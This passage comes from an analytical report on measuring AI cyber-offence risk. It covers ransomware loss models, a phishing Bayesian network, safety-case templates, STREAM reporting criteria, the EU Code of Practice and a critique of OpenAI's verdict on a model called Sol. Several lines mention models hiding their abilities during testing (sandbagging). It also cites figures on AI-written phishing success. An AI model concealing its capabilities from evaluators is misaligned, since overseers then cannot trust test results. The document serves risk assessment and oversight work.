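The team checked whether the baseline was plausible. If every affiliate earned about as much as the criminals in this scenario, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year. The analysis firm Chainalysis put the real total for 2024 at $813 million, so the baseline is at least the right order of magnitude.

Murray and colleagues next turn a benchmark score into a level of ability. The best BountyBench result they knew of came from OpenAI's o3, which had found the flaw in five tasks. The team had ranked 47 tasks from easiest to hardest, and these five ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st, which adds up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including the 15th would take the total past 113, so the team treated o3 as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The model had solved only two of those 14, along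 with three much harder ones. The team calls the procedure imperfect.

For Cybench, they used the score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they matched to a challenge that took the fastest human team 43 minutes.

The table gives the simulated experts' most likely values, with the 5th to 95th percentile range in brackets. It leaves out four steps that AI barely changed.

| Factor | No AI | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks used |
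|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking groups | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Getting in | 60% | 66% (18–93%) | 77% (25–92%) |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% (10–92%) | 60% (23–90%) |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% (18–95%) | 82% (26–95%) |
| Moving between machines | 65% | 70% (45–86%) | 71% (46–89%) |
| Encrypting the data | 80% | 82% (69–93%) | 84% (69–95%) |
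| Victim pays | 30% (15–50%) | 34% (12–63%) | 30% (12–62%) |
| Ransom, if paid | $550,000 | $627,000 ($192,000–$1.14m) | $625,000 ($223,000–$1.28m) |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 ($300,000–$1.5m) | $703,000 ($279,000–$1.84m) | $761,000 ($381,000–$1.53m) |

No single factor changes much, but the changes multiply. Combining the most likely values as in the baseline gives an estimated loss of about $258 million a year with the best AI of late 2025, two and a half times the baseline. The estimate rises to about $590 million a year with an AI that solves the hardest tasks.

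This is only a rough comparison, because the ranges are lopsided. An attacker's chance of getting in, for example, is most likely 66% but could be as low as 18%. Multiplying the most likely values for the nine steps gives an 11% chance of a successful attack, but a low value at any one step reduces the whole product. In the simulation, which uses the full ranges, the most likely chance is 1.6%, with a range from 0.4% to 15%.

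The simulated losses are therefore lower, and very uncertain. For the best AI of late 2025, the most likely loss is $103 million a year, with a range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. For an AI that solves the hardest tasks, it is $196 million, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion. The $103 million isn't comparable to the $102 million baseline, which comes from simple multiplication and isn't the peak of a lopsided distribution, so the closeness of the two figures doesn't mean that AI adds nothing.

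### Results for all nine scenarios

The best AI of late 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, and expected losses were higher still for an AI that solves the hardest tasks. None of the four main factors explained most of the increase across scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the most important factor, partly because the simulated experts thought attacking more often would increase the risk of getting caught. AI didn't consistently help novices more than experts, or the reverse.

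Estimated risk rose the most for invoice fraud by amateurs. The simulated experts described current models as already good at writing personalized emails and researching victims. Neither benchmark tests these skills, so the estimate relies much more on the simulated experts' prior assumptions about AI than on any test score.

The expected loss fell in two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware at large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues think the way the simulated experts set their ranges also contributed. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the average of the distribution they used is:

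average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline for some quantity is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 0 to 100, with an average of about 23. If a simulated expert then estimates that AI raises the most likely value to 12, but gives a range of only 5 to 20, the average falls to about 12. The expected loss drops by nearly half even though the expert's most likely value rose.

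### Did human and simulated experts agree?

The simulated experts' estimates of the chance of completing each step were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower than the humans'.

These differences also multiply, so if simulated experts put the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage each at half the human figure, their total is an eighth of the human total. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts estimated a much larger increase in risk from AI than the simulated ones did, in places more than ten times as large. Since only simulated experts assessed the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the results may be systematically too low.

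The human estimates weren't necessarily right, though. The team invited 43 experts, and nine took part. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline, which the expert had apparently ignored. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The simulated experts made a similar mistake, sometimes estimating less harm from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though they had been instructed that such an AI could also solve all the easier ones.

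### Phishing as a Bayesian network

Jackson and colleagues made a similar proposal in January 2026, based on a critique of the developers' thresholds. They object that the thresholds are vaguely worded and all or nothing, so a model just below the line counts as safe. They also think the thresholds concentrate on spectacular attacks, such as taking over a fully patched company, and could miss AI making ordinary attacks cheaper. Many frameworks, though not Google's, also compare a new model with earlier AI, which can hide a gradual rise in danger.

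In a 2023 draft of its framework, OpenAI suggested a more measurable threshold, under which a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled people's speed on key hacking tasks. OpenAI later dropped the threshold, and Jackson and colleagues don't know why.

They recommend Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of the things that affect a risk, with probabilities attached. Each node is a variable, such as whether an email filter catches a message. An arrow from one node to another means that the first changes the probabilities of the second. SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, with the benchmark scores as the starting nodes.

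Jackson and colleagues use the example of phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to get someone to click a link or reveal a password. The nodes in their network include how well the AI writes and whether an email filter works, and the outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. They drew the network but didn't use it to calculate a risk.

They do cite figures that are enough for a small calculation. In an experiment by Heiding and colleagues, 54% of people clicked on links in phishing emails that an AI had produced automatically, compared with 12% for traditional phishing. If half the phishing emails that reach a company's staff come from AI, the chance that any one of them gets a click is:

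0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.33

If AI writes 90% of the emails, the chance of a click rises to about 50%. The network also works backwards, from a click to the email's likely source. If AI writes half the emails and an employee clicks on one, the chance that AI wrote it is 0.27/0.33, or about 82%.

A company's defences can matter more than how well a phishing email is written. In the same experiment, a language model detected 97.25% of the phishing emails with no false alarms. With a filter that good, only about 1.5% of AI-written emails would both get through and get a click. The true figure would probably be higher, because real attackers would rewrite their emails to get past the filter. A test of how persuasively a model writes doesn't account for filters.

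Test results enter the network as evidence about particular nodes, alongside expert opinion and data on real attacks. Jackson and colleagues suggest counting an expert's opinion as a number of imaginary observations, depending on how confident the expert is. Suppose an expert thinks a model will succeed at a task 30% of the time, and that opinion counts as 20 observations, 6 of them successes. If the model then succeeds in 25 of 50 real tests, the combined estimate is 31 out of 70, or 44%. As more tests are added, the expert's opinion affects the estimate less.

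This works for a task that testers can measure directly, but it doesn't show how much a good CTF score should raise the estimated chance of breaking into a real company. Jackson and colleagues admit that nobody has a standard method for turning test results into such probabilities. SaferAI asks experts to estimate them instead.

### Do the estimates avoid the problems of test scores?

Numerical risk estimates saturate too, because once a model solves the hardest tasks an estimate is based on, any stronger model gets the same estimate. Murray and colleagues chose their two benchmarks partly because models couldn't yet solve most of the tasks, but Cybench scores rose from about 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 within a year. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra might well get the same estimate, although only Astra completed the UK institute's hardest range.

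SaferAI could replace the benchmarks with harder tests and is working on adding cyber ranges and records of real incidents. But experts would have to make new estimates for each new test, which takes weeks or months. In the ransomware scenario, each expert had to give 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons. Unlike test scores, the results are still in dollars when the test changes, so old and new estimates remain comparable.

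The figures can also look far more precise than they are. SaferAI's table gives the most likely loss with the best AI of late 2025 as $103,297,672.4354, although the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom. Murray and colleagues publish the ranges and recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions. But the ranges show only how unsure the experts felt, so if all the experts share a mistaken belief about ransomware gangs, the true value could easily be outside the range.

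Shared mistakes are the most serious because they compound when the estimates are multiplied. If the estimates for all nine steps are 10% too high, the overall chance of success comes out at about 2.4 times the true value (1.1^9). If each estimate is equally likely to be 10% too high or too low, independently of the others, many of the errors cancel and the typical overall error is only about a third. The experts in the study saw the same baseline and read the same kinds of reports, so their errors probably weren't independent.

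The formula assumes that attackers can use everything the AI can do, although developers' safeguards will stop some of them, and that companies don't improve their defences in response. Both assumptions make the estimates too high. On the other hand, the method can't include entirely new kinds of attack, and Murray and colleagues think it may not capture rare catastrophes well. It also treats the number of attacks and the profit from each as independent, although a very profitable attack would attract more criminals.

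It would be simpler to show experts everything known about a model and ask how much damage to expect. They could then allow for profits, defences and anything else the formula omits. SaferAI prefers narrow questions because experts find them easier, and because those answering a broad question may imagine different attacks. It also wants to know which step contributes most to the risk, so defenders can concentrate on it. These are good reasons, but experts can agree about every step and still disagree about whether multiplying the steps gives the right total. SaferAI hasn't yet tested which approach predicts better.

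### Are rough numbers better than none?

SaferAI's main defence is that when people publish numbers, others can see exactly where they disagree. When the human experts discussed ransomware, for example, some thought AI would bring in many new attackers. Others replied that the main barrier to joining a ransomware gang is trust, not skill, and that one gang had required new affiliates to deposit a bitcoin. Researchers could investigate which barrier matters more, whereas it is hard to investigate whether a model gives "meaningful" help.

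SaferAI compares its work to the early days of risk assessment for nuclear reactors. Before the 1970s, the US nuclear industry mostly argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. In 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic estimate of the probability of severe accidents. Critics attacked its numbers, and the commission withdrew part of its support in 1979. But the study had found that small failures contributed more to the risk than the large ones regulators worried about. A few months after the commission's decision, a series of small failures caused the accident at Three Mile Island. Regulators now use this kind of analysis routinely, with a benchmark of less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation.

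Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) add an example from aviation in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. US regulators require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators can set such a limit only because engineers estimate how often parts fail.

The nuclear comparison supports publishing rough numbers early, but it doesn't show that AI risk estimates will become as reliable as nuclear ones. Engineers can measure how often a pump fails, and publishing the result doesn't affect how the pump works, but criminals and security teams change what they do in response to published cyber risk estimates.

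Real losses could eventually show whether the estimates are accurate. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts ten times as much damage and the yearly figures don't change, something is clearly wrong. Smaller effects would be hard to detect. According to a survey by the security firm Sophos, the average ransom payment halved between 2024 and 2025, so a doubling caused by AI could easily go unnoticed among ordinary yearly changes.

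### What about the developers' verdicts?

Neither group has applied its method to a particular developer's verdict. SaferAI came closest by using o3, which OpenAI had placed below High, to set its level for the best AI of late 2025. But it estimated what attackers could do with the best AI available, and didn't assess whether OpenAI had classified o3 correctly. Jackson and colleagues hope developers will use Bayesian networks before releasing a model, but have offered only an unfinished example.

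SaferAI's researchers directly criticize how developers reach verdicts in general, but in their two papers they don't call any company's below-threshold verdict wrong. They argue that a capability threshold measures the source of the harm rather than the harm itself, so a developer can't tell whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough. They also think thresholds expressed in words are easy to reinterpret when they become inconvenient.

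SaferAI's results wouldn't overturn OpenAI's verdict on o3 either. In its ransomware scenario, even the top of the range for an AI that solves the hardest tasks is $2.9 billion a year, far below the hundreds of billions that OpenAI counts as severe harm. That scenario covers only one narrow type of attack, and SaferAI says its nine scenarios don't add up to the total risk from cybercrime. Testing a verdict this way would require many more scenarios and a much better estimate of the rare attacks that could cause most of the damage.

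## What would an adequate argument for a verdict contain?

Nobody can yet check a below-threshold verdict against a reliable estimate of harm, so a developer has to defend it with an argument. OpenAI's published argument about GPT-5.6 Sol took up a few paragraphs of a system card. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and railways write much fuller arguments, called safety cases, to show that a system's risk is acceptable. They break a broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence.

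### The 2024 template

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) outlined a possible safety case about hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, and the UK's AI institute, and drew on earlier templates for self-driving vehicles. Their template sets out every step of a rule-out. It uses an inability argument, in which the developer tries to show that a model couldn't cause unacceptable harm even with no safeguards.

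1. **Main claim.** Releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer splits this into known kinds of attack, which it can test for, and new kinds, which it can only watch for after release. For the new kinds it needs a plan for revising the argument and another for taking the model offline quickly.
2. **Risk models.** Each one combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical person with no hacking expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer starts with the easiest harmful attacks, because a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones.
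3. **Proxy tasks.** The developer picks one set of CTFs for finding flaws and another for exploiting them. It sets the pass marks by estimating, ideally from experiments, how people at different skill levels would do without the model.
4. **Test results.** The model must not raise the non-expert's score to that of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level up. Outsiders check the results for errors.
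5. **Elicitation.** The developer shows that it brought out the ability an attacker of that kind could, and that the model wasn't hiding any. Against sophisticated attackers, this means improving the prompts, tools and training until further work gains very little.

The template also lists ways the argument could fail, which safety engineers call defeaters. A new kind of attack might do its damage before anyone notices, and a developer has strong reasons not to withdraw a model from sale. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so the list of risk models may be incomplete. Developers may choose tasks that their model happens to be bad at. A state may have better data than the testers for training the model to hack. Goemans and colleagues suggest remedies for some of these, such as cautious pass marks and outside review of the tasks, and leave others to whoever writes the full case.

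The worked example relies on CTFs, and Sol has saturated OpenAI's, so an inability argument of this kind would now fail. A developer with a strong model has to make a narrower claim, for instance that the model can't do what Critical describes, and rely on safeguards for what it can do. The template also concerns decisions to release a model, so a safety case based on it wouldn't have covered the internal test in which the attack on Hugging Face began. Goemans and colleagues had noted that decisions before release matter too.

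Similar reasoning has appeared since, though it may not have come from the template. OpenAI's argument about GPT-5.3-Codex went from skills to tests, much as the template goes from risk models to proxy tasks. The European Union's Code of Practice, discussed below, requires developers to state when their justification would stop holding, which means listing some of its defeaters.

### What the developers say

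The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report on cyber thresholds, based on discussions among its member companies, accepts the critics' main objections to CTFs and ranges. It adds that companies elicit their models' capabilities in different ways, which makes their scores hard to compare. One test will rarely settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a verdict should depend on several kinds of evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute gave a similar warning about relying on a single benchmark, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

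The Forum also recommends testing the bottlenecks that hold attackers back, by checking whether a model does five things much better than existing tools: planning attacks, finding new zero-days, writing complex malware, gaining wider access inside a system, and attacking a hardened target without human help. It says developers should state their assumptions about the attacker and consider matching each threat to a particular test. All of this would fit into a safety case.

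The report leaves the hardest decisions to the companies. It describes "significant" uplift as a matter of judgment, and says that companies agree little on what counts as best practice in security and that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence shows that a model has reached a threshold. A company could follow all of the report's advice and still reach almost any verdict on a borderline model.

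Some of this vagueness is avoidable. In the Forum's table of thresholds, Meta describes a well-protected company network as, for example, "Fully patched, MFA-protected", meaning it has current updates and requires a second proof of identity at login. That description is still loose, but a tester could build a network to match it, whereas OpenAI's term "hardened" doesn't specify any protections to include.

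### STREAM

A developer could have a sound argument and still publish too little for anyone to check it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* to fix this for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. They consulted 23 experts, including some at AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria in six groups: the threat a test is about, how the test works, elicitation, the model's performance, a comparison such as human scores, and how the developer interpreted the results. A report gets one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

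One criterion covers Stein-Perlman's complaint about secret thresholds. For full credit, a developer has to say which scores would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent, why, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. In the model answer, a score below 60% is strong evidence that the ability is absent, but a higher score is only slight evidence that it's present. Another criterion is whether the developer says what evidence would have changed its overall conclusion.

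STREAM grades only how well a developer reports its tests, so a developer could score full marks by perfectly describing a very poor test. Readers would then at least know how poor the test was.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the criteria to three reports published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, and 8 of 22 for another. No test in the Claude Opus 4 report scored above 11 of 23, and none in the Gemini 2.5 Pro report scored above 5 of 19. None of the three reports gave an example question, fully described elicitation, or stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusion. All three graders had helped write the standard, and they said some grades were a matter of opinion, but they let the companies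 dispute the grades before publication.

Two examples from Reed and colleagues show why the missing details matter. OpenAI used an easier version of a virology test, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, so o3 looked no better. On the harder version that the test's makers recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and roughly level with them on the others.

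McCaslin and colleagues thought it would be "relatively straightforward" to extend STREAM to cyber, but no cyber version seems to have appeared. Most of the criteria would need little change. A cyber report can give the number of tasks, the model version, the safeguards switched on, the number of attempts, the margin of error and a human comparison, such as how long an expert needs. A cyber version would also need some criteria of its own:

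- the limit on tokens and time, and whether the score was still rising when testing stopped;
- which defences the testers turned off, and whether anyone was responding to alarms;
- how much help the model got, such as source code or partial solutions;
- how the testers scored cheating.

OpenAI already reports more clearly on biology than on hacking. For each of seven biology tests in the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI gives a numerical indicative threshold and explains where it came from. On one test of fixing laboratory protocols, the threshold is 54%, the 80th-percentile score in a group of 19 scientists with PhDs. In its written account of the cyber CTFs, OpenAI says only that all three GPT-5.6 models exceeded the High threshold. Human baselines should be fairly easy to get for CTFs, though they would be harder to get for a days-long search for zero-days.

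### The EU's Code of Practice

Of these standards, only the Code has a regulator to receive the evidence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon and Anthropic.

The text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* names cyber offence as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. Signatories have to apply their risk tiers with a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for later improvements to the model. They must also send a report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, normally by the time the model goes on sale. The report includes:

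- a detailed justification for accepting the risk, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold;
- all results relevant to the risk, with an account of how the developer scored the tests and elicited the model;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- any available reports by outside evaluators.

The random samples are especially useful because they prevent a developer from selecting the transcripts that suit its verdict. The AI Office can also ask for more samples.

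Signatories generally have to bring in independent evaluators. The article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives exceptions for when the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or when the developer can't appoint anyone qualified. After release, signatories must normally give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They usually can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

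Developers also have to keep the justification current. A serious incident or near miss that materially undermines the argument is a reason to update it, even if it involved only a similar model. In any case, developers must normally update the reports on their most capable models every six months.

The public gets much less information than the regulator. Signatories only have to publish a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. They may remove sensitive details from it. They also define their own tiers. The experts who led the drafting doubted that the AI Office had enough staff to enforce the rules, and backed a proposal to expand its safety unit to 100 people.

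### How the standards compare

The last column refers to the six steps of a rule-out: (1) a precise threshold, (2) relevant tests, (3) testing at full strength, (4) a result below a cutoff set beforehand, (5) a shortfall that would also appear against real targets, and (6) a verdict that stays true after release. The cost entries are rough estimates.

| Standard | What it demands | Who checks | Cost to the developer | Steps covered |
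|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case template (Goemans and colleagues) | Every claim tied to evidence, with known weaknesses listed | Outside reviewers, but no fixed body | High: human baselines, thorough elicitation, monitoring | 2 to 6; leaves the overall level of acceptable risk to others |
| Frontier Model Forum report | Several kinds of evidence and stated assumptions | The developer | Low, since companies already run most of the tests | Discusses 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, but sets no firm test for any |
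| STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues) | A full account of each test and its interpretation | Anyone who reads the report; a third party for secret details | Low: often a few sentences per criterion | Lets readers check 2 to 5; asks for a forecast relevant to 6 |
| EU Code of Practice | Measurable tiers, a safety margin, a justification, test samples and updates | The AI Office and outside evaluators | High and continuing | All six, though developers set their own tiers |

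The standards mostly complement one another. A safety case sets out the argument, STREAM makes the tests behind it readable, and the Code gives someone the right to see the parts that aren't public. Jackson and colleagues, who prefer numerical risk models, also want developers to let others inspect how their tests are designed and scored. None of the four standards specifies what "hardened" means.

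### The Sol verdict as a safety case

OpenAI's main claim would be that Sol is below Critical. This claim has two parts, one about the vulnerability condition and one about the attack condition. The template's list of risk models might always be incomplete, but by definition a model can reach Critical only through these two conditions. OpenAI would have needed to support the following claims with what it had published by 9 July.

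| Claim | Published support | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sol doesn't meet the vulnerability condition | No complete exploit chain against targets including Chromium and Firefox | The number of targets and attempts; what "standard configurations" excluded |
| Sol doesn't meet the attack condition | AISI's ranges and Irregular's long scenarios | Any test that OpenAI assigned to this condition; a definition of "hardened" |
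| OpenAI tested Sol at full strength | Campaigns lasting days with a "high" computing budget | The size of the budget, and a comparison with what an attacker could spend |
| Sol wasn't hiding its ability | Separate work on deception by Apollo Research | Any use of that work in the cyber argument |
| OpenAI set the line beforehand | A complete exploit chain is a clear line | When OpenAI chose it |
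| The verdict also covers Terra and Luna | Both models are smaller and did worse on the CTFs | Evidence that CTF scores predict exploit writing |
| The verdict will stay true | Safeguards and a phased release | The results or events that would change it |

The gap in the claim about Terra and Luna is the least worrying, since it would be surprising if a smaller model that is worse at CTFs were much better at breaking browsers. The gap in the claim about the attack condition is the most serious, because Sol did well on AISI's ranges. AISI cautioned that the ranges were simpler than real company networks, but this doesn't show that Sol would have failed on a real one.

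In a safety case, OpenAI's admission that benchmarks can't capture every use of a model would be a defeater of the last claim, and the company would have had to say how it would address that defeater. Stronger safeguards are a sensible response to the risk, but they aren't evidence that Sol lacked the ability.

The verdict was probably correct, since later tests suggest that Sol was below Critical. But writing all this out would have shown OpenAI's own reviewers, before the intrusion, that half of the main claim had almost no support. OpenAI could then have tested Sol on a defended network, or said that it had ruled out only one of the two conditions.

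A safety case would also have needed revising after the attack on Hugging Face, to explain which claims the attack had weakened and why the verdict still held. In August, OpenAI released an updated Sol and again treated it as High, but repeating the rating does not by itself provide that explanation.

### Would disclosure help attackers?

Publishing some details of the tests would help attackers. If testers find prompts and tools that make a model much better at hacking, a full description would show others how to do the same. A sample task could also reveal an unfixed flaw in a real product. Reed and colleagues add that elicitation methods may be commercially valuable, which gives companies another reason to keep them private.

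But much of what was missing from the Sol argument isn't dangerous. A criminal gains nothing useful from learning how many software projects OpenAI attacked or when it chose its pass mark. McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer show sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, which would then confirm in the published report that it had seen them. This works only if the body really is independent and says what it checked.

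Checks whose results stay entirely secret solve less of the problem. The Next Web (2026) reported that US federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models. The results could help the government decide what to do about a model, but outsiders couldn't use them to judge a company's verdict.

### Could a company write the argument to fit its decision?

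A company that has already decided to release a model can work backwards to an argument, and a tidy diagram may make a weak argument more persuasive. McCaslin and colleagues point to Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. A developer can cheat less blatantly by choosing tests its model fails, so that it looks safe, or by deciding after seeing a score that the score isn't worrying.

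Reed and colleagues want companies to publish in advance an indicative set of results that would suggest a much higher risk. A company that then got those results and kept its verdict would have to explain itself in public. They don't think the set has to be binding, because the science is young and a developer may have good reasons to change its mind.

Probabilities would also show how uncertain a safety case's conclusion is. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats each claim as either true or false. But a developer that is fairly confident of every step should be less confident of the whole argument. If each of the six steps of a rule-out is 90% likely to hold, independently of the others, the chance that all six hold is about 53% (0.9^6).

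### Do the tests age too fast?

Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, that evaluations meant to last for years "are saturated in months". A standard that named particular tests would soon be useless. A safety case also takes time to write, and the developer may have a new model by the time outsiders have reviewed it.

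This is a good reason not to write the name of a test into a law or a framework. It's a weaker objection to safety cases, because the claims last longer than the tests. Sol's successor, like Sol, has to fall short of both conditions to stay below Critical, so OpenAI could keep the structure of the argument and replace VulnLMP with something harder. It would have to set new pass marks and redo the human comparisons each time, which would take most of the effort.
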